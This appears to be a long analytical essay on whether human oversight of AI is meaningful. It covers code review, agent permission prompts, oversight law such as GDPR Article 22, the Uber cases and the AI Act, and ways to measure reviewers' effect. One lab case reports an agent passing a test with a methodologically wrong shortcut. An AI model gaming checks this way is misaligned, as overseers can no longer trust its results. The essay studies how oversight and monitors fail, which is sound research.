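The other interpretation is that the harm doesn't show up in reverts. Someone has to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change before they can undo that change, and fewer people were now reading the code. Counting reverts also leaves out faults that programmers repair in place, and code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability.

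A fairly large effect can also barely change the overall revert rate. Suppose the company normally reverts 1% of its changes, and losing human review doubles that rate for the 21% of changes that no longer get it. The overall rate would rise only to about 1.2%. A shift towards safer kinds of change could easily offset that increase.

The records are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't rule out a gradual decline. The company chose which changes bypassed human review, so those changes may have been the safest ones. It also gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many newer code repositories, where the gains in output were larger, so other companies may see different results.

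Adding an automated reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce the work left for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that the workload of software project maintainers mostly rose after their projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. People submitted substantially more pull requests in the first month after adoption, which may have used up some of the time the tool saved.

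### Pull requests without a recorded review

Public projects have even less visible human review of AI-written code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing software. They found no recorded review for 61%. Of the 12,975 with a review, AI agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both took part in reviewing the other 4,034, or 31.1%. (The paper's text gives 40.34%, which doesn't match its own counts.) People therefore visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

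People may have looked at some of the other 84%, because the researchers counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no review comments, even if someone had read and approved it. At the company He and colleagues studied, this method would have missed the human review of about half of all pull requests, including before the surge.

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones, so AI authorship alone does not explain the low rate of participation.

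In those projects, 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests were commands to an AI agent, for example to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues separate these commands from human review because the commands don't evaluate the code. But a command that makes an agent rewrite code has more influence on the program than the comment "looks good to me", which they counted as human review.

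### What reviewers say about their work

Logs can't show why reviewers comment less. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and survey responses from 2,590. Of those asked, 71% said they had shifted their reviews towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed.

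This could be a better use of people's time. One interviewee expected automated checks of small errors to allow much richer discussion of larger questions. But many reviewers seem to have had little choice. When asked how often they review less thoroughly than they want to, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". Pressure to review faster had increased for 42% and decreased for 13%, and 56% found review more mentally draining than before.

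AI has also made it harder to decide which changes need careful reading. Reviewers used to go by the author's experience and past work, but those are poor guides if the author let an agent write the code and didn't check it. Among respondents, 49% said authors now fail more often to explain their own changes, while 26% said this happens less often.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents didn't automatically reject AI-written pull requests, but they wanted a change of limited size, a reason for it, evidence of testing, and a person who would take responsibility for it after merging. Rahman and colleagues call the absence of such information "reviewability debt" because the reviewer has to make up for it. Time spent working out what a change is for would count as review, but it leaves less time to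 look for faults.

At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, developers who used AI to help them review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had never used it, perhaps because the busiest reviewers were the most likely to try it. Even so, 78% of those who used it said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made reviewing faster. These are opinions, though, and reviewers can become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate. Only about 9% of the people invited to take the survey gave usable responses, so those with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

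Many reviewers were deliberately limiting what they read closely. When asked which strategies they now used more than before, 57% said they were more selective about what they examined within a pull request, 40% said they sorted their queue by importance or by where they could contribute most, and 36% said they judged how risky a change was before deciding how closely to read it. If these reviewers judge well, they could read much less code and keep most of their influence.

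### Do people save their attention for important decisions?

Users of Claude Code seem to be selective too. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan describes how the agent would carry out a task, so rejecting it can redirect all the work that follows, whereas refusing a command usually stops only one step. Users may therefore be focusing their attention on the decision that gives them the most influence.

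The two rates alone can't establish that, because most commands are harmless and a user might reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. The experiment in which testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands is better evidence that people don't read command requests carefully. Anthropic reports no similar test with faulty plans, so we don't know how many faulty plans people catch.

Many users also write rules that stop some permission requests from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off.

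A narrow rule, such as one allowing a tool that only reformats code, can save attention with little risk. But many of the rules are much broader. Allowing every Python command is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to someone else. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says many users set up such blanket rules for convenience.

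If users were saving their attention for risky commands, they would presumably keep their rules narrow and look more closely at the remaining requests. The approval rate rose from 93% in the earlier post to 97% in the later figure. Better models or a change in who uses the product could explain the increase, but it doesn't suggest that people have become more selective.

Cursor, another maker of coding tools, raises the same concern in its post *Auto-review*, where Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests. Both companies offer automated checks as an alternative, so they have an interest in making manual approval look bad.

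Users may change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude work without individual approvals more often. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

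Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary, which would be a sensible way to save attention. But an agent that doesn't stop for approval may also do more in each turn, which gives the user more to interrupt, so the interruption rate could rise even if people watched no more closely.

### One fly in place of the group

To step in at the right moment, a person has to recognise that something has gone wrong. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, describe how hard this can be. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In their account, effective oversight has four components:

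- **Knowledge** means understanding what the system can do and how it might fail.
- **Observation** means being able to see and interpret what it is doing, including its intermediate steps.
- **Control** means being able to direct its work, for instance by limiting which files it can open.
- **Intervention** means stepping in to stop or correct it in time.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Knowledge and observation together resemble what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, while control and intervention resemble causal power. Separating knowledge from observation is useful when the system is an agent, because an expert who knows exactly how an analysis should be done may still be unable to see how the agent did it.

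In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The scientists found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

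A reviewer who checked only the final numbers would have approved this result, no matter how many times they checked. Looking once at the right intermediate step could have exposed the error. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

But finding the right step can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour just to read at 240 words a minute.

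The lead researcher had found a quicker check for another task, in which an agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he first checked whether their lines on a graph moved in opposite directions. This takes a few seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it.

Human review also misses some errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The lines on the graph would still alternate and look plausible.

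People can also apply their knowledge before the agent starts. The laboratory's scientists debated whether to give an agent only a goal and some data, or to add intermediate steps and other guidance. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the shorter instructions. Detailed instructions give the scientist more influence over the method, but writing them takes expert time, and someone still has to check whether the agent followed them.

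These cases show how an agent can fail, but not how often. The laboratory's staff were specialists looking for failures, and they examined the agents' records afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously. An ordinary user with less expertise and other work to do would probably miss more.

### Who takes the blame?

If a reviewer approves something harmful, the log contains that person's name. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can be blamed for an automated system they had only limited control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

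One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Early news coverage blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters and its designers had left the operators without crucial information.

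The operators had a great deal of influence, because shutting off the pumps made the accident much worse, but they didn't steer the reactor towards safety because they didn't know what was happening inside it. Elish accepts that they made serious mistakes but objects to treating them as the whole explanation.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Its safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a medical example in which a chatbot recommends a medicine that is unsafe for a patient, and people blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the error.

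Code reviewers could be in a similar position. If their workload doubles but their hours stay the same, they have half as long for each change, while the log has twice as many approvals in their name. The extra approvals would give the company more people to blame for a fault without making anyone more likely to catch it. One developer in Newman and colleagues' study complained that responsibility was moving from authors to reviewers.

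A reviewer can still be responsible. Someone who had an hour to read a short change and approved it unread could have done better, and so could a user who switched off permission requests just to save time. It is much less fair to blame someone whose manager expected 50 approvals by the end of the day.

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or make it redo its work, and give those people the time and training they need. After a failure, investigators could then check whether the person who approved the work could realistically have prevented it.

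## What must a human do for involvement to count as meaningful in law?

Human involvement in a decision can also change the rights of the person affected. If a bank's software refuses a loan by itself, European data protection law usually lets the applicant ask for a person to reconsider, but the applicant may have no such right if an employee played a real part in the refusal. Companies therefore have a reason to add a person to the process, and courts and regulators have to decide whether that person did enough, which is usually called *meaningful human involvement*.

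### Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant one.

An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs the decision for a contract with the person, has authority under EU or national law, or has the person's explicit consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

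Under 2017 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision (summarised in Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). Otherwise, a company could escape the rules on automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". Even with this requirement, *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment, and that these systems appear to escape the prohibition.

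### Uber's fraud team

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers after its software flagged them for fraud, and the drivers took the company to court in Amsterdam. Uber said that a specialist team investigated each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, the district court accepted in 2021 that this was meaningful human intervention.

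The drivers had not contested Uber's account of the team, and Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The paper still calls the case clear-cut, because a whole team had taken the decisions.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, Uber relied on a procedure in which software applied dozens of rules and employees then had to consider other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud. But Uber had not explained how the employees influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the court had no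 examples or figures for cases in which employees spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then made the final decision.

The court found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). A barrister from Fountain Court had advised the drivers' side.

Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. The interview gave the driver a chance to tell employees something that the software didn't have in its data. It doesn't prove that the employees influenced the outcome, since they may already have decided and the driver still lost the account.

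The two courts considered much the same procedure, but they differed mainly because the appeal court expected Uber to show what its employees had actually done. Having two people agree to every deactivation shows effort, but the number of fraud signals they dismissed would have been better evidence of influence.

In a related case, Ola, another ride-hailing company, used a computer system to fine drivers for rides the system classed as invalid. No person took part in these decisions, so the district court did not have to decide whether human involvement was meaningful. In 2021, it ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and how they affected the decisions.

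The absence of any person also led to a much larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber disputes part of this, maintaining that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed, and the EDPB's October notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, records no final ruling.

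### Relying on somebody else's score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied credit scores to banks, which decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

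*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) interprets the judgment as applying even when the person responsible has formal and practical power to decide. Under this interpretation, a loan officer's authority to ignore the score would not be enough if the final decision still depended decisively on the score.

This is closer to a test of influence than the 2017 guidelines are, because it considers the outcome as well as what the officer is allowed to do. But close agreement doesn't prove that the officer was inattentive. An officer who studied every file and concluded that applicants with low scores couldn't repay would also refuse nearly all of them. The informative cases are those in which the score and the rest of the file support different decisions.

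### The UK's new test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK version have generally allowed solely automated decisions with significant effects. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

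A decision is solely automated under the new law if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports criticism that the law is ambiguous and encourages token involvement. For most decisions, however, the old law gave organisations a stronger incentive to add a person, because doing so could make a forbidden decision lawful. Now it mainly saves them from providing the safeguards required for solely automated decisions. The old incentive remains for decisions that use sensitive data.

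The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft criteria on 31 March 2026. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can have an actual impact on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
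- take account of the relevant data and factors.

A person must review the decision before the organisation applies it. Designing the system or entering data into it doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions. The organisation should also record how the person took part.

In one of the regulator's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The regulator counts this as meaningful involvement. The example does not require the manager to have ever decided against a warning.

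The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, and a new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's work on 30 September. The Commission's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, so the March text was probably still a draft. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and it asked companies for evidence about AI agents by 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

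### What employers thought they were doing

The regulator also spoke to about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, quoted by Chambers and Partners, was that many employers with automated recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions as part of this process". A&O Shearman, a law firm, reports that these employers often used the tools without effective human oversight. They may therefore have owed applicants safeguards without realising it.

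In 2024 only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) notes that many organisations instead classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". The ICO infers from the low figure that many systems retain some human involvement, but its findings on recruitment suggest that this involvement may not always be meaningful.

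The same document cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The survey covered many uses of AI besides decisions about people, so it doesn't contradict the recruitment findings. But an organisation that says it checks outputs hasn't shown that its checks meet the legal test.

The draft guidance also rules out relying on occasional spot checks, because some decisions would then have no human involvement. Reviewing every decision may not be the most effective use of a reviewer's time, though. A recruiter with ten hours to review 1,000 applications has 36 seconds for each. If they instead spent six minutes on each of the 100 applications closest to the cut-off, they might correct more mistakes, but the other 900 applicants would receive solely automated decisions. The regulator's position makes sense because each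 applicant has rights of their own.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for its customers to take.

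The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The provider has to make each of these possible only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Article 14 names automation bias but requires providers only to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Wrong suggestions still misled the doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. A reviewer can be aware of the bias and still not know which suggestion is wrong.

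Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It is much easier for an inspector to test a stop button or check a training record than to find out whether an employee thought about a case. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human made a decision.

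The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Uber also described a rule requiring two employees to agree, but a second employee adds little protection if they simply accept the first one's conclusion.

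The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, they would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Capacity, conduct and results

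Article 14 mostly concerns what an overseer is able to do. The UK criteria cover both capacity, such as authority and training, and conduct, such as considering the relevant data. In the Uber case, the appeal court wanted evidence of conduct. None of these tests requires an organisation to show that human review improves its decisions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a more demanding definition. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The paper isn't meant as a legal interpretation, so an organisation that doesn't meet this definition hasn't necessarily broken the law.

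The paper also challenges the common assumption that a person with the authority to override a system will be able to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

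Power and understanding weren't enough to make human review meaningful in Australia's Robodebt scheme either. From 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and the government demanded repayment when the two didn't match. Employees were responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume. Explanations from a system can also create false confidence. In one experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations.

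The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a process is automated if people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This seems a sensible precaution, but the organisation would still need to find out whether its reviewers agree with the system for good reasons.

A reviewer could satisfy every item on the UK regulator's list and never change a decision. Suppose a trained loan officer with full authority reads 200 files carefully and agrees with the software each time. If 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong, an officer who catches half of the errors would have less than a 1% chance of agreeing 200 times in a row, so this officer probably catches fewer than half. If only 0.1% are wrong, that chance is about 90%, so the agreement is very little evidence of how well the officer catches errors. Knowing the officer's authority and the time spent on the files would not help distinguish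 these cases.

Requiring a changed outcome in every case would still be a mistake. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies human involvement by its causal role, raises the question of someone who monitors a system and deliberately doesn't intervene. That person may have made a real decision if they would have stepped in had the facts been different. A strict requirement of "actual impact" would discount their judgment whenever they agreed with a correct recommendation, and would give reviewers a reason to make needless changes. It makes more sense to assess results over many decisions and check that someone properly considered each one.

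### The right to a hearing

Human review can also serve purposes that have little to do with accuracy. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that Article 22 is sometimes called "the Kafka provision". In Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, a man is prosecuted without ever learning what he is accused of. Even if the court were always right about guilt, it would still have treated him badly.

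On this view, respecting a person's dignity means giving them reasons for a serious decision and a chance to reply to someone who can respond. An error rate doesn't measure either. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, gave a similar reason for the Uber fine: "A computer should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are so serious. The authority based its finding on the lack of human intervention, so it didn't need to prove that the drivers were innocent.

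A hearing can also make decisions more accurate. A driver whom the software flags for apparently taking a detour to raise the fare may know that the usual road was closed, but can say so only if Uber explains the accusation. Metikoš makes the same point about contesting decisions in general, and notes that the appeal court required that drivers get enough information to understand the reasons for a decision.

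But the court applied this right to an explanation only to solely automated decisions. If a company shows that an employee was meaningfully involved, the affected person may lose the right to learn how the algorithm contributed. Metikoš criticises this limit and prefers the broader approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that wasn't fully automated. The final AI Act partly fills the gap with a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on many kinds of high-risk system, even if a person made the final choice.

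Dignity is a good argument for giving people a hearing, but not for every kind of human involvement. The HR manager in the UK example can review the lateness data without speaking to the employee. That review would count as meaningful involvement even if the employee had a good excuse and no chance to explain it.

A conversation with a reviewer doesn't help much if the reviewer has no intention of reconsidering. It may be worse than an openly automated refusal, because the person spends time on an appeal that can't succeed. To provide a fair hearing, a reviewer must be willing to overturn a decision if the person gives a good enough reason, but doesn't have to overturn many. An organisation could look for evidence of this willingness by checking whether its reviewers' replies address what the person said.

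## What would show that oversight effort had an effect?

People outside an AI company can usually see how much it reports spending on oversight, but they can't retrain its models or watch its reviewers work. Whether they can learn anything from the spending depends on who would find it worthwhile to spend that much.

### What outsiders can infer from spending

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied a similar problem in hiring. An employer can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be, but can see how much education the applicant has. Education can separate productive workers from unproductive ones even if it teaches them nothing useful for the job, provided that getting it is less of a burden for productive workers, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

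Suppose public trust is worth 10 to an AI company, and people trust any company that puts in e units of oversight effort. Each unit costs an effective overseer 1 and an ineffective one 2, perhaps because the ineffective one's staff take twice as long to find and confirm each flaw. Doing the work therefore leaves the effective company with a net gain of 10 − e and the ineffective company with 10 − 2e. If people require between 5 and 10 units, only effective companies do the work. Below 5 units, both do it, and above 10, neither does. If each unit cost both companies 1, they would always make the same choice, so people could not tell them apart by their effort, however much they required.

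Raising the requirement within that range doesn't make it more informative. A requirement of six units already keeps out the ineffective companies, so raising it to nine would only require more from the effective ones.

Spence also shows that a requirement can persist even when meeting it conveys no information. Suppose half of all companies are effective and nobody can tell which. People give any company that puts in two units of effort half the trust they would give one they knew was effective, and they give the rest none. That trust is worth 5 to a company, and the effort costs effective companies 2 and ineffective ones 4, so they all make the effort. Outsiders learn nothing from it, but a company that stopped would lose their trust.

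In Spence's model, employers eventually find out how productive their workers are and correct any mistaken beliefs about education. People who trust a company because of its oversight budget seldom find out whether the oversight worked, so their mistakes can last much longer.

Preference labels cost careful and careless developers about the same, since a labelling firm has little reason to charge the careless one more. The careful one may still spend more overall because it hires experts and checks their choices. Test hours are similar, since anyone with money can hire testers or rent computers. Sign-offs cost careful developers more, because a reviewer who reads a change closely might need ten minutes, while one who just clicks "approve" needs a second. If each sign-off cost an effective overseer $2 and an ineffective one $1, and meeting the requirement were worth $10 to either, only the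 ineffective one would meet a requirement of between 5 and 10 sign-offs. A very large number of sign-offs per reviewer is therefore a reason to suspect careless review.

A company could better signal that its oversight works by letting outsiders test its safeguards and publish the result. Suppose a company gains 10 points of trust if it passes and loses 15 if it fails, and that companies with effective oversight fail 10% of the time while those with ineffective oversight fail 80% of the time. A company with effective oversight can expect to gain 7.5 points from the test (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15), while one with ineffective oversight can expect to lose 10 (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 15) and would rather not take part.

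Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this kind of reasoning to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Among other signals, they discuss money that a company has already spent and commitments that it would suffer for breaking. Spending on labelling is a signal of the first kind. A public promise to hold back any model that fails a named test is a signal of the second kind, and a company risks much less by making it if it expects its models to pass. But the promise is informative only if outsiders can find out how the model did.

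Even a perfect signal would only identify an effective company. In Spence's main example, education signals workers' ability without making them more productive. A company could likewise prove its competence with a long series of tests that had no influence on its model.

### Audits as ritual

Outsiders who can't judge an organisation's work often rely on auditors. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that much auditing had become a ritual. Auditors often check an organisation's own system of controls instead of the work itself, and organisations respond by producing the records that auditors want to see. People can then be reassured even though nobody has found out whether the work is good.

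AI oversight could easily have the same problem. An auditor can confirm that a company has a review policy and that trained staff signed every form, without learning whether those staff would notice a dangerous output. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers may create an illusion of control. Among the measures proposed at the Dagstuhl meeting, Langer and colleagues list documentation and adherence to protocols, on which a company could score well without influencing anything. They also list the AI system's performance with and without oversight, which measures influence directly.

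Records are still worth keeping. A signed form is poor evidence that a review worked, but investigators may need it after an accident to find out who saw what.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Approval rates are tempting to audit because a computer can calculate them from any log. For example, two reviewers might each check 1,000 actions by an AI agent, 10 of them dangerous. One reads carefully, while the other blocks 3% of actions at random, so the second reviewer's figures are averages.

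| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous actions blocked, out of 10 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Safe actions blocked, out of 990 | 21 | 29.7 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 3% |

Dangerous actions are so rare here that the approval rate depends almost entirely on what reviewers do with safe ones.

The catch rate is much better, but anyone can raise it to 100% by blocking everything. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, deals with this by separating *sensitivity* from *threshold*. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell dangerous actions from safe ones. (Doctors use the same word for the catch rate itself.) The threshold is how suspicious an action has to look before the reviewer blocks it. If suspicion follows a bell curve for safe actions and another of the same width for dangerous ones,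 sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(share of safe actions blocked)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The careful reviewer's d′ is about 3.3, and the random reviewer's is 0. The testers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would have a d′ of about 0.8 if they also blocked 3% of harmless ones.

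If a manager tells the careful reviewer to stop holding people up, and the reviewer then blocks only one safe action in 1,000, the catch rate drops from 90% to about 59% at the same sensitivity, while the approval rate rises to 99.3%. The reviewer can still tell dangerous actions from safe ones as well as before, so more training wouldn't help, but changing the instruction would.

Low sensitivity (a low d′) needs a different remedy. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, point out that overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. A company that found low sensitivity would still have to work out which of these steps had failed.

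Calculating a catch rate or d′ requires knowing which actions were dangerous. Ordinary logs don't record this, so researchers have to create cases with known answers or find out the answers later.

### Training without the human data

The most direct way to measure the influence of preference labels is to train matching models with and without them (*ablation*), as Autodesk's researchers did with the architects' preferences.

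Two training runs can differ by chance, so comparing one model trained with the labels to one trained without them isn't enough. Suppose three models trained with the labels admit their mistakes 70%, 72% and 74% of the time, and three trained without them do so 59%, 62% and 65% of the time. The averages differ by 10 points. With only one model of each kind, the developer could have found a gap anywhere from 5 to 15 points.

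The measured effect of human labels also depends on what else is in the training data. A model might admit its mistakes 60% of the time with no labels, 80% with human labels alone, 80% with AI labels alone and 82% with both. Removing the human labels from the full mixture would lower the rate by only two points, although adding them when there are no AI labels would raise it by 20. A company deciding whether to keep paying its labellers needs the two-point figure, while the 20-point figure shows whether labellers can teach a model to admit mistakes.

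Ablation is expensive because every comparison needs another training run. Developers can save money by using a smaller model, but the results may not carry over to a larger one, as Autodesk's comparison of different model sizes showed. A developer that wanted an impressive result could bias the comparison, for instance by tuning the settings of the model trained with labels more carefully than those of the model trained without them. It could also measure 50 behaviours and publish only the three that changed most. Outsiders can guard against both by asking for the full settings of both models and a list of behaviours fixed in advance.

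### Tracing an output to its training data

Ablation measures the effect of a whole dataset. Data attribution tries to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. One common method, the influence function, estimates how the output's probability would change if the model had seen an example slightly more often:

influence ≈ gₒᵀ H⁻¹ gₑ

Here gₑ is the direction in which training on the example pushes the model's weights, gₒ is the direction that would make the output more likely, and H measures how quickly the model's training error grows as the weights move in each direction. An example has a large influence if gₑ is close to gₒ in direction and moving the weights that way doesn't greatly increase the error on the rest of the training data.

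Nobody can calculate H exactly for a large model, so Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic approximated it for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found that influence was usually spread over many training sequences, so an auditor probably couldn't trace a refusal to one labeller's decision.

Attribution estimates how much each training example influenced a model. With RLHF, the estimate can be wrong for the reward model and again for the language model. Attribution could still help an auditor find groups of labels that matter, such as those about medical questions. The auditor could check the result by removing the examples with the highest estimated influence, retraining, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

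Attribution takes far less computation than retraining the model once for every example, but the auditor needs the weights and the training data, which few companies share. A company doing its own attribution could report only a few outputs for which human-written examples ranked highest. Reading the examples may not explain much either, since student models in the subliminal learning experiments picked up traits from numbers that looked meaningless.

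### Planting errors

Airports have long used seeded-error tests to check their screeners. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals the test. Undercover investigators also try to carry weapons through checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News reported that US screeners had missed 67 of 70 such attempts, a catch rate of about 4%. Nobody could have inferred that rate from the enormous number of passengers screened.

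To test AI reviewers, a company would add faulty outputs to their normal queue without marking them, count how many the reviewers stop, and withdraw the rest before they do harm. It should also count how many sound items the reviewers block. If the reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted faults, their true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. If they catch 8 of 10, it could be between about 49% and 94%.

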